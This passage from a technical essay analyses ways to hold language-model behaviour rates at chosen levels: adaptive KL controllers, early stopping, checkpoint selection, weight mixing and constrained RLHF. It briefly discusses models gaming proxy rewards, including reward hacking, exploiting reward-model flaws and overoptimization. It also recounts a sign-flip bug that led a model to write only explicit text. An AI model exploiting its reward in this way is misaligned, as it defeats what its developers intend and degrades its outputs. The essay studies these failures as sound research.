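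Resets also remove the resting point. If each stage ran until it settled, every reset would multiply the odds by exp(Δr/β) again. The rate of medical advice would rise from 5% to 20%, then to 54% and 85%, even if the developers' estimate of the gap were exactly right. The penalty would limit the change in each stage, but the final rate would depend on the number of resets.

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues cite the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and note that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. They also warn that leaving it out risks reward hacking when the score comes from a reward model or a judge.

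### A controller with a setpoint

Even with a fixed reference model, the same β can produce very different distances from it. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence of π* is σ²/(2β²). With σ = 1 and β = 0.3, that is 5.6 nats, but with a reward model whose scores are twice as spread out, it is 22 nats. Ziegler and colleagues put their rewards on a common scale, but runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made the runs hard to compare.

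For some experiments, they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

1. Estimate the current KL divergence from the model's responses.
2. Subtract the target, then divide by the target to get a relative error.
3. Limit this error to between −0.2 and 0.2.
4. Multiply β by 1 plus 0.1 times the limited error.

Suppose the target is 6 nats. At 6.6 nats the relative error is 0.1, so β rises by 1%. At 9 nats the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 3 nats, β falls by 2%. Because of the limit, β can't double in fewer than 35 updates.

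An adaptive KL penalty is a feedback controller, with a setpoint, a sensor and a correction that depends on the error. Ziegler and colleagues used a setpoint of 6 nats when training a model to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats when training for positive sentiment. People preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 86% of comparisons for descriptions and 88% for sentiment.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes its rule for adjusting the penalty coefficient β as a proportional controller in log space, since each change in log β is proportional to the clipped KL error. But β carries over from one update to the next, so log β is in effect a running sum of past errors. If we treat β as the controller's output, this is integral control. The controller can therefore settle only when the KL error is zero, whereas a fixed β does not hold the KL at a chosen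 value. It can also suffer from windup, because β keeps rising while the model is too far from the reference model, even if the model is already moving back.

The loop also carries two quantities from one step to the next, the model's weights and β, so the KL divergence can overshoot its target in the strict sense. But the overshoot would be in the model's distance from the reference model, and a developer who cares about medical advice or refusals has not set a target for either.

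### Equal distance, different behaviour

If training could change only medical advice, a KL target would also be a behaviour target. A distance of 0.14 nats would mean a rate of 20% regardless of the size of the reward gap, because the controller would adjust β to compensate.

With two behaviours, the KL target no longer determines the rate of each. Suppose the model also ends 5% of its answers with a summary, independently of the medical advice, and the developers want each behaviour in 20% of answers. They set the target to 0.28 nats, the combined KL divergence of the two changes. If the two reward gaps are equal, both rates settle at 20%. If the gap for summaries is twice as large, summaries settle at 26% and medical advice at 12%. The KL divergence is still 0.28 nats, so the controller has no error to correct.

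The KL penalty also doesn't distinguish changes the developer wants from changes in the opposite direction. If a reference model refuses half of all borderline requests, a model that refuses 75% of them and a model that refuses 25% are both 0.13 nats away, so they incur the same penalty even if the developer wanted fewer refusals.

The KL targets that Ziegler and colleagues used would barely restrict a single behaviour. Six nats is enough to turn a behaviour that appears in one response out of 400 into one that appears in every response. KL is also averaged over prompts, so a change that affects few prompts adds little to it. Raising the rate of medical advice in responses to medical questions from 5% to 100% adds 3 nats if every prompt is a medical question, but only 0.03 if one prompt in a hundred is. Gao and colleagues note that small, well-aimed changes can alter a model's behaviour substantially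 while adding little KL, and that other changes add KL without affecting the reward.

In an accident during the work of Ziegler and colleagues, the KL penalty kept a model's text fluent while its behaviour became about as bad as the raters' instructions could describe. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

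### When the controller goes wrong

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported an early failure of this controller in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*. They used it with PPO to train a 125-million-parameter model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward began to fall partway through the run. Without a KL penalty, the same model reached a higher reward but moved much further from its starting point.

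According to Zhu and colleagues, the model had strayed so far that the KL penalty outweighed the reward. Windup, in which β keeps rising after the model has begun to return, would produce the same pattern. They plotted the reward and the KL divergence but not β, so we can't tell from their results whether windup occurred. They attribute PPO's instability to the controller, although they also saw some instability without it, and larger models trained more steadily.

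Their own method keeps the strength of the penalty fixed and trains the model directly towards a distribution with the same exponential form as π*. Raising that strength from 0.1 to 1 changed the level at which the model settled, as the formula suggests.

*SAFE* (Maity, 2026) describes a more sudden collapse in a run that combined a standard KL penalty with a modified critic, the network that predicts how much reward a response will earn.

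| Training step | Estimated KL | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| 1,450 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 1,500 | 1.36 | 0.59 |
| 1,550 | 2.89 | 0.41 |

These KL figures are averages per token, so the last one would amount to about 350 nats over a response of 120 tokens.

A true KL divergence can't be negative, but an estimate can, because programs often calculate it token by token from the text the model samples, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Suppose the trained model gives two tokens a 50% chance each and the reference model gives them 60% and 40%. The log-ratio is −0.18 for the first token and +0.22 for the second, so the true divergence is 0.02 nats. A batch with more of the first token than the second can have a negative average log-ratio.

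Maity's explanation is that the negative estimates led the controller to lower β. Under the rule of Ziegler and colleagues, any estimate below 80% of the target reduces β by 2% per update. After 150 such updates, β would be down to 5% of its earlier value, and the penalty would barely restrain the model when it started to move. Restoring β would then take at least 150 updates, and this collapse took only 150 steps.

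That account is plausible, but Maity does not report the β values that would confirm it. The paper also gives a formula for the standard penalty, β · |KL − target|, which would penalize the model for negative estimates instead of ignoring them.

The negative estimates probably came from a biased sensor as well as chance. In another of Maity's runs, the estimate averaged −0.241 over 2,000 steps, which is much too low for sampling noise alone to explain. One possible cause of the bias is a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate the responses and those used to score them.

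### SAFE's moving threshold

Maity's remedy, SAFE, replaces the fixed target with a moving threshold. It applies no KL penalty while a smoothed estimate of the KL stays below the threshold. Above the threshold, the penalty grows with the square of the excess, and it is larger when the model's token choices have become less varied. SAFE also uses two critics and gives more weight to the lower of their predictions.

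A PID controller moves the threshold. Its error is the smoothed reward's rate of improvement minus a target of 0.001 per step. The program adds the proportional, integral and derivative terms to a base threshold, then multiplies the sum by a factor set by the phase of training, from 0.8 on a plateau to 1.5 at the start. It keeps the accumulated error between −1 and 1 to prevent windup, and the threshold between 0.1 and 0.6 nats per token. At SAFE's average response length of 127 tokens, the threshold is between 13 and 76 nats per response, looser than either target Ziegler and colleagues used.

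The setpoint here is a rate of improvement. When the reward rises faster than intended, the controller loosens the constraint, which allows the reward to rise faster still. This is unusual, because a controller normally counteracts deviations from its setpoint. Maity reasons that a model making good progress should be constrained less, but a rapid rise in the proxy reward can also mean that training has begun to exploit a flaw in the reward model.

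SAFE's reward also grew far more slowly than the target rate for most of the run. Its average rose by 0.02 between the first and last thirds of training, whereas the target rate would have required a rise of about 1.3. The error must therefore have been close to −0.001 for long stretches, which is enough to bring the accumulated error to its lower limit in 1,000 steps. The integral term would mostly have tightened the threshold gradually, rather than in response to events in training.

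Maity compared SAFE with PPO on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, over 2,000 steps.

| Measure | PPO | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.689 | 0.725 |
| Average reward, last 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.729 |
| Falls in reward of more than 20% | 2 | 0 |
| Average estimated KL | 0.131 | 0.173 in one table, −0.053 in another |
| Final estimated KL | 0.692 | −0.054 |
| Short-term variability of estimated KL | 0.526 | 0.306 |

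SAFE's reward was steadier than PPO's and 5% higher on average. The two methods ended almost level, so most of the advantage came from avoiding PPO's periods of low reward. These rewards come from the reward model whose scores the training was maximising, so they don't show whether the responses were any better.

The paper's abstract also claims "superior KL control", but the figures only partly support this. The estimated KL fluctuated less from step to step. But the paper prints two different averages for the same run, one above PPO's and one below zero, and its test found no significant difference in KL between the methods (p = 0.10). The final estimate of −0.054 can't be a real divergence, so it is poor evidence that the model stayed close to its reference. SAFE also applies no penalty when the estimate is negative, so it remains vulnerable to the sensor fault that Maity blames for the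 earlier collapse.

The text presents an earlier version of the controller's average absolute KL of 0.241 as a substantial improvement on PPO's 0.131, although a larger figure would mean a greater distance. That run's KL estimate averaged −0.241. Its KL varied less over the short term than SAFE's (0.294), but its average reward was lower than PPO's and it had the same two crashes.

Maity acknowledges that the experiments cover one model, one data set and one reward model, and do not separate the effects of the critics, the penalty's dependence on variety and the PID controller. The PID controller may therefore have contributed little or nothing to the steadier reward. Repeating the run with the threshold fixed at its average value would be a simple test of this.

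## Stopping early and choosing a checkpoint

If the reward pushes a behaviour from 10% up towards 100%, the rate must pass through 30%. A team that wants 30% can stop training at that point, even if neither the reward nor the KL penalty would hold the rate there. It can also train for longer, save checkpoints and go back to the best one.

### Stopping while the rate is still moving

Early stopping ends training when the rate reaches its target. The rate is still rising at that point, and more steps would carry it past the target. Closing a tap when the water in a jug reaches the half-litre line works the same way, since nothing in the tap or the jug holds the water at that line.

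In the simplest version, open-loop aiming, the team copies the stopping step from an earlier run. In the follow-up-question example, the rate reaches 30% at step 97. If the next run uses new comparisons that make the reward gap 20% larger, the rate will be 40% at step 97, and a team that only counts steps won't notice.

It is safer to measure the rate during the run and stop when it reaches the target. However, a biased evaluation will stop the run at the wrong level, and no later correction will make up for the mistake.

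The measurements also have to be frequent relative to how fast the behaviour changes. At 30%, the rate in the example is rising by 0.44 points per step. A team that saves checkpoints at steps 25, 75 and 125 will have one at 22% and the next at 45%. Halving the learning rate would let it save twice as many checkpoints over the same range, but the run would take twice as long. A slow evaluation does less harm than an infrequent one. If people need a week to read the responses, training can continue while they read, and the team can return to any checkpoint it has kept.

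### What a late stop costs

Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If it reaches 5 nats after 500 steps, it will reach about 20 after 1,000 and 45 after 1,500. A team that evaluates every 500 steps and plans to stop at 20 nats will therefore end up at about 45 if it misses the evaluation at step 1,000.

Quality falls less sharply than one might expect from these numbers. In the law that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, gold reward depends on the square root of the KL divergence, and this square root grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Under this law, training for x times the number of steps needed to reach the peak gives x(1 − ln x) of the maximum gain in gold reward.

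| Steps, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 97% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 97% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |

Stopping at half the optimal number of steps loses 15% of the gain, while stopping at twice that number loses 39%. A team that doesn't know where the peak lies should therefore prefer to stop early. It may need to run its first evaluation very soon, since some DPO runs peak a quarter of the way through their data.

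Stopping late matters more for a behaviour rate than for quality, because quality levels off near its peak while the rate keeps changing. In the follow-up-question example, training 25% too long raises the rate from 30% to 43%. If quality also peaked at step 97, the same delay would lose only 3% of the quality gain.

### A stopping rule that doesn't need the gold reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for teams that can't measure the true reward during training. The rule requires only an upper bound on how wrong the proxy can be.

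They study a decision problem with a finite number of states and actions. They describe a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by listing how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is then a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy reward and the true reward each correspond to a direction in the space that contains it.

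The angle θ between the two directions measures the proxy's error. In a problem with a single decision, the cosine of θ is the correlation between the two rewards across all possible actions. A correlation of 0.87 corresponds to an angle of 30°, and a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°.

Training starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward, provided that θ is below 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to slide along it. Let φ be the angle between its new direction and the proxy's. Each unit of distance now gains only cos φ times as much proxy reward as before. The true reward's direction may be a further θ away, and if φ + θ exceeds 90°, moving on may reduce the true reward. That happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

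proxy reward gained per unit of distance < sin θ · the largest possible gain per unit of distance

With θ = 30°, training stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below half its maximum. With θ = 60°, it stops at 87% of the maximum. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem has it right.)

If θ is an upper limit on the angle, the true reward can't fall before training stops. If the gain per unit of distance also never rises during the run, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case. But if the team has underestimated the angle, the rule may give no protection.

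Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, using proxies at various angles to the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the allowed angle might fall, even if most of the others would still be rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

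Applying the rule to a language model would be difficult. The list would need an entry for every token after every possible text, so a team would have to estimate distances from samples, which Karwowski and colleagues warn may take substantial resources and give noisy results. They suggest estimating the angle θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements. But θ weights every possible action equally, and most possible responses are gibberish that no model would write, so a correlation measured on ordinary responses would not be enough to find it.

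### How much KL a set of comparisons can support

A KL budget is a more practical stopping rule because a team can estimate the KL divergence at every step. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues worked out how this budget should depend on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

The theory assumes a large stock of possible responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response has probability p of suiting a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a particular prompt, and they provide no information about the other responses. For large N, the best of N draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log N) above average, so the number of comparisons limits how good a response the model can find.

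The KL budget K sets a second limit, because it restricts how selective the model can be. A budget of K nats allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K responses. Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair among √(2M) responses comes close to this limit. This uses about M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. For large M and K, the gain is then at least about σ · √(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. Random errors in the labels change the constants for finite budgets but not the form of the law.

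The gain therefore grows as √min(log M, K). More comparisons don't help when K is smaller, and more divergence doesn't help when log M is smaller, so the divergence budget K should grow in proportion to log M.

This growth is very slow. With natural logarithms, log M is 6.4 for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data justifies only about twice the KL budget and increases the achievable gain by about 40%. If 6 nats is the right budget for 10,000 comparisons, the right budget for 100,000 is about 7.5 nats.

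The rule doesn't set the first budget, because that depends on p, which nobody knows for real prompts. If p were 1%, the data from 300,000 comparisons could run out anywhere between 2.0 nats (the lower bound) and 8.7 nats (the upper bound).

Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. They then ran best-of-n sampling against each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

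For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. But a curve in log M did almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better than √log M when a third of the labels were wrong. The √log M curve had a statistically significant advantage only for the larger proxies with error-free labels. Results were similar when the experimenters replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of responses that imitates the best solution of the KL-penalised objective.

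The evidence for slow growth is strong, but it supports the budget rule less directly because the fits describe the size of the peak gain, not the KL divergence at which it occurs. The experimenters also enlarged the data set by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit of more comparisons may have come from more varied prompts.

In the theory, going over budget is useless but not harmful, because the proxy makes the best possible use of the comparisons. Harm arises in practice because real reward models use the comparisons less well.

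None of these experiments trained a language model with reinforcement learning. According to Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL budget in nats from a best-of-n experiment would probably stop reinforcement learning much too soon. The advice to increase the budget slowly may still apply, but someone would have to test it in training.

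### Choosing among checkpoints

Laboratories usually report choosing between models by a general measure of quality. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) compared penalty strengths by having a large model judge summaries of 1,000 posts. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, Meta, 2026) selected groups of coding models by the share of test problems they solved. Such scores can improve while a particular behaviour gets worse. OpenAI's launch evaluations for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o did not include a test for sycophancy.

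Even a team that measures every behaviour it cares about may find no checkpoint that meets all its targets. Suppose the developers in the follow-up-question example also want 20% of replies to recommend further reading, up from 5% in the reference model, and that both behaviours have the same reward advantage. Questions reach their 30% target at step 97, when only 9% of replies recommend reading. By the time recommendations reach 20%, at step 183, 76% of replies end with a question.

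The two rates trace a curve when plotted against each other, and the pair of targets is a single point. The curve will pass through that point only by luck, and the chance shrinks with each additional behaviour. Choosing a checkpoint only selects a point on the curve, so moving the curve itself towards the target requires different comparisons or a different reward.

### Why the best-looking checkpoint looks too good

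Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints that all refuse exactly 20% of harmless requests, and it tests each on 500 such requests. The standard error of a measured rate is √(0.2 · 0.8/500), or 1.8 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent measurements is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true rate, so the best-looking checkpoint appears to refuse only 16.7% of the requests.

If every checkpoint answers the same 500 prompts, the errors are not independent. For example, the set may contain unusually tricky requests, which raise all the measured rates together. If such shared errors make up three quarters of the variance, selection makes the winner look 1.7 points too good instead of 3.3. The shared error remains, however, and comparing checkpoints won't reveal it.

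Selection is still worthwhile when the checkpoints' true rates differ. If the true rates and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the best-looking of 20 checkpoints will appear 4.7 points better than average, and about half of that advantage will be real. The arithmetic is the same as for best-of-n sampling with a noisy proxy reward, except that the samples are whole models instead of responses.

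The remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts and report only that result. In the first example, the new measurement will average 20%, with a standard error of 1.8 points on 500 prompts or 0.9 points on 2,000. But if the team dislikes the result and picks another checkpoint, the fresh prompts have become part of the selection, and the team needs new ones.

Zheng and colleagues checked their own selection in this way. They chose a group of five models that beat the best single model by 3.3% with 250 attempts per problem. Because they had chosen the group on those same problems, they did not treat the gain as an estimate of future performance. On newer problems, the group helped only when it could make many attempts and submit many answers. A group chosen on the newer problems did better.

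Validating on fresh prompts of the same kind doesn't protect against a change in what people want. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels and are then tested on different preferences. Early stopping based on validation data from the original domain performed worse than the paper's proposed method, and in one difficult setting the stopped model had not improved even on the original domain.

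### Mixing the weights of two checkpoints

If one checkpoint has a rate of 22% and the next has 45%, a team can try to make a model in between by mixing their weights:

w = (1 − λ) · w_A + λ · w_B

At λ = 0 this is model A, at λ = 1 it is model B, and at λ = 0.5 it is their average. If the logit of the behaviour rate changed evenly with λ, the average would have a rate of about 33%, and λ = 0.39 would give the intended 30%. The logit need not change evenly, because a neural network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights.

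In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng and colleagues trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing tests. Some training runs used only tests with small inputs, which a slow program can pass, while others also used large inputs. On hard problems, training with only small inputs led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, while adding large inputs led to more wrong answers. Mixing a model from each kind of run gradually replaced one type of failure with the other, and the share of problems solved stayed nearly constant.

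However, a developer who tracked only this constant share would have missed almost all of the change in which problems the models could solve. Across the full range of mixtures, which extended beyond the two trained models, 24% of the hard problems were solvable at every setting, 29% at none, and 47% at only some.

Mixing can also change a behaviour abruptly. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) mixed two released versions of Qwen3-4B, one that answers directly and one that first writes out its reasoning. The table gives the share of responses with explicit reasoning and the average response length on a mathematics test (AIME 2025) and an instruction-following test (IFEval).

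| λ (weight of the reasoning model) | Explicit reasoning, mathematics | Tokens, mathematics | Explicit reasoning, instructions | Tokens, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15,097 | 0% | 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 16,794 | 0% | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 12,448 | 1.6% | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 11,189 | 69.9% | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 12,681 | 99.6% | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 17,574 | 99.9% | 1,556 |
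| 1 | 99.9% | 22,813 | 100% | 2,091 |

Nearly the whole change takes place between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6, although Wu and colleagues describe this as smooth and precise control. To get explicit reasoning in 30% of the mathematics responses, the right setting is about 0.473 if the logit changes evenly between 0.4 and 0.5. An error of 0.01 in either direction would then give 21% or 41%. In a larger model with 30 billion parameters, the transition occurred between 0.5 and 0.8, so a setting found on one model may not work on another.

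Length was even less predictable. On the instruction-following test, the mixture at λ = 0.4 wrote more than three times as much as either original model. A mixture of two acceptable models can therefore have a fault that neither has, so developers need to test it like any new model.

These studies may differ partly because of how far apart the original models were. Between checkpoints at 22% and 45%, the logit changes by only about 1, so the rate is nearly linear in λ. The logit changes much more between a model that almost never shows a behaviour and one that almost always does, and the rate stays near 0% or 100% for most of the range of λ. Mixing neighbouring checkpoints from one run should therefore give finer control than mixing two very different models.

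Some developers simply average models. Wu and colleagues cite Kimi k1.5, whose developers averaged a model that reasons at length with one that reasons briefly. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, an equally weighted average falls in the steepest part of the curve.

### Extrapolating past the last checkpoint

Setting λ above 1 continues in the direction of training without further training. This can help if training stopped too early, but only if that direction remains useful beyond that point.

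*Correctness vs Efficiency* reports a fairly wide safe range for extrapolation. For the larger coding model, extrapolating past either of the two trained models by half the distance between them continued the trade-off with little change in the share of problems solved. Much further out, the models often ran out of tokens before they finished an answer. The safe range was narrower for a smaller model.

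Zheng and colleagues propose using extrapolation to remove a fault. Developers would train one model with a loose reward that encourages the fault and another with a strict reward, then extrapolate from the loose model past the strict one. When the researchers doubled the distance from the loose model, programs that solved the same problems ran 1.14 times as fast on average. The method works as intended only if the two models start from the same weights and their training differs only in the reward. It could also overcorrect, which in this case produced more wrong answers.

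*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extrapolated from checkpoints at steps 0 and 300 of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Performance on a mathematics test rose as the extrapolation went further, peaked at step 900, and then declined. The difference between two early checkpoints gives the direction of training only approximately, and extrapolating to step 900 triples any error in it. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) compared weights extrapolated from the first 75 steps with the weights from a real 500-step run. The extrapolated weights differed from the real ones in both direction and size, and the gap widened over time.

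For preference training, the clearest evidence comes from *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on different shares of the same data, extrapolated each trained model away from the starting model, and measured length-corrected win rates against GPT-4.

| Share of the preference data | Win rate after training | Win rate after extrapolation |
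|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

Extrapolation helped most after training on 20% of the data. The extrapolated model outperformed the one trained on all the data, and stayed slightly ahead even when that model was extrapolated too. With less data, the direction of extrapolation was probably too inaccurate. With 40%, a small extrapolation made responses much longer without a comparable improvement in quality, apparently because the model had learned that longer answers tend to be preferred.

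The length problem also appeared in released models. Extrapolation raised the win rate of one 20-billion-parameter model by 10.1 percentage points, but by only 2.4 points after correction for length. Extrapolation exaggerates everything that training changed, including unwanted habits, and like early stopping, it sets no target for any of these changes.

### Changing the penalty's strength after training

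Liu and colleagues found a way to adjust the strength of the KL penalty after training, when the model generates its responses. Their method uses the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them. Dividing β by λ raises the exponential factor to the power λ. Up to a constant, this factor is the ratio between the trained and reference probabilities, so the solution for the new penalty is

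π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y)]^λ

The two models are therefore enough to work out the result of a different penalty. A λ below 1 simulates a stronger penalty, and a λ above 1 simulates a weaker one.

In the medical example, a reward gap twice as large as expected took the rate from 5% to 54% instead of the intended 20%. Setting λ = 0.5 halves the change in the logit and brings the rate back to exactly 20%, without any new training. In general, for a behaviour with a constant reward advantage, the right setting is

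λ = ln(target odds/reference odds) / ln(trained odds/reference odds)

The exact calculation would require a sum over every possible response. Liu and colleagues instead mix the two models' scores for each next token, with weights of λ and 1 − λ. To check this approximation, they compared it with models retrained with the corresponding penalties. In a toy task that rewarded summaries within a certain range of lengths, the two approaches produced similar length distributions. When they trained a model with β = 0.1 to summarise Reddit posts, the approximation suggested that a weaker penalty would improve the summaries, and retraining confirmed this.

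Large values of λ made the output worse. One model, asked how to make a fake credit card, gave instructions at λ = 0 and a clear warning at λ = 1, but became incoherent at λ = 10. Another, trained to rewrite lists of arguments without inventing anything, began to copy them word for word at λ = 5. The method also roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate a response, because both models must run. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find a good penalty, then retraining once with that value.

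Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, avoid storing two complete models by adding one layer to the model and applying preference training only to that layer. The scores with and without the layer can then replace the two models' scores. In their version of Qwen2.5-7B, various abilities respond differently to the same setting.

| λ | Win rate on difficult requests (Arena-Hard) | Second turn of a conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) |
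|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 7.01 | 82.2% | 56.4% |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 7.53 | 77.8% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 6.70 | 72.7% | 58.4% |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 5.94 | 69.0% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 5.58 | 65.5% | 61.1% |

Each column except the last peaks at a different setting, and truthfulness is still rising at λ = 2. These are test scores, not behaviour rates with targets, and λ is not a training step. Still, the scores support the idea that a single path through different training strengths rarely suits every behaviour at once.

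One advantage of adjusting λ over early stopping is that a team can measure the behaviour rate, change λ, and measure again as often as it likes. If the target is 20% and the measured rate is 25%, the team can correct the error with the next setting. This is a manual closed loop with a stated target, and each correction takes only as long as an evaluation. The team should still confirm the final setting on fresh prompts, because trying many values of λ is also a form of selection.

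But one dial can hold only one behaviour at its target. Liu and colleagues extend their formula to several rewards, each with its own weight. These weights would work as separate dials only if training on one reward left the other behaviours mostly unchanged.

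## Training objectives that contain a target level

A team can also write the intended level of a behaviour into the training objective, so that the pressure on the behaviour disappears or reverses once the model reaches that level. This encourages training to settle there, but the team still has to work out what the level should be.

### Finding the point where a reward stops helping

When Gao and colleagues optimised a proxy reward, quality peaked at a certain score, but the objective still rewarded higher scores. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) propose measuring the score at that peak, which they call the proxy point, and making it the target. Raising the reward beyond the proxy point lowers true quality.

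The model is GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. It reads a few lines of a conversation and writes the next one. Two rewards compare its reply with the one in the transcript. METEOR measures the overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier assigns both replies to the same type, such as informing or asking, and 0 otherwise. An average intent reward of 0.48 therefore means that 48% of replies match the transcript in type, so the average is also a behaviour rate.

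To measure true quality, they averaged six automatic scores, three for overlap with the transcript and three for the variety of the text. They then did ten training runs without a KL penalty, five on METEOR alone and five on intent alone. In both cases, quality rose and then fell. Since the best level of one reward may depend on the level of the other, they modeled quality as a function of both and looked for its highest point. The targets in the main experiments were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

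Developers usually sum several rewards using fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues instead give each reward a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the average reward is below its target and falls while it is above. They compared several ways of using the targets.

| Method | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a fixed mix of the rewards, with a limit on KL | Lower quality than the two best methods |
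| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance from the targets, with fixed weights | Lower quality than the two best methods |
| All-PPO | Maximise the rewards, but keep each at or below its target | Rewards stayed below their targets; training was unstable |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model, but keep each reward at or above its target | High quality; intent kept rising past its target |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model, but keep each reward at its target | Highest quality at the end, by a small margin; both rewards came close to their targets |

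The last two differ in the range of their multipliers. In μ-PPO, the multiplier on a reward lies between 0 and 1, so training can ignore a reward that is too high but can't push it down, except perhaps through the pull towards the original model. In ξ-PPO, the multiplier can go as low as −1, and a negative multiplier makes training lower the reward.

Like the objective −(p − p*)² for a behaviour rate, PPO-SAT penalises the squared distance from a target. That objective scores a whole batch of replies, but Moskovitz and colleagues' formula for PPO-SAT appears to score each reply separately. With an intent target of 0.48, a reply that matches would lose 0.52², or 0.27 points, and one that doesn't match would lose 0.48², or 0.23. If the program works this way, the intent part of the reward favours replies that don't match, which may be one reason PPO-SAT did worse.

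### How much the targets matter

The comparison with ordinary PPO was reasonably fair, because Moskovitz and colleagues also allowed ten preliminary runs to choose PPO's fixed weights. They then moved ξ-PPO's targets up or down by 10%, to about 0.53 or 0.43 for intent. With the lower targets, quality improved faster at first but levelled off too low. With the higher targets, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered.

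The formula for the weights helps to explain why high targets do damage. The weight on staying close to the original model is 2 − w₁ − w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the two rewards. If both rewards stay below their targets for long enough, w₁ and w₂ approach 1 and the weight on staying close approaches zero. With unreachable targets, training therefore eventually stops keeping the model close to the original.

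Targets also made the results depend less on the length of the run. Fixed weights that work well for 128,000 steps may be wrong for a longer run, because the rewards keep rising. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long without changing their settings, ξ-PPO's quality was more stable than PPO's.

Finding the targets took ten runs, so the researchers also tried to find them within a single run. Their search starts with three pairs of targets, which form a triangle on a chart of METEOR against intent. ξ-PPO moves the model towards each pair in turn, and the search evaluates the model's quality there. It then replaces the worst pair, usually with a point on the opposite side of the triangle, and repeats. No pair may take up more than an eighth of the run.

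This search used 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one, and achieved high quality. The search also makes training a closed loop with respect to true quality, since each evaluation affects the next targets. But one search stopped at a local peak instead of the highest one. Moskovitz and colleagues add that the range of achievable targets was small, so the starting triangle had a moderate chance of already containing a good pair of targets.

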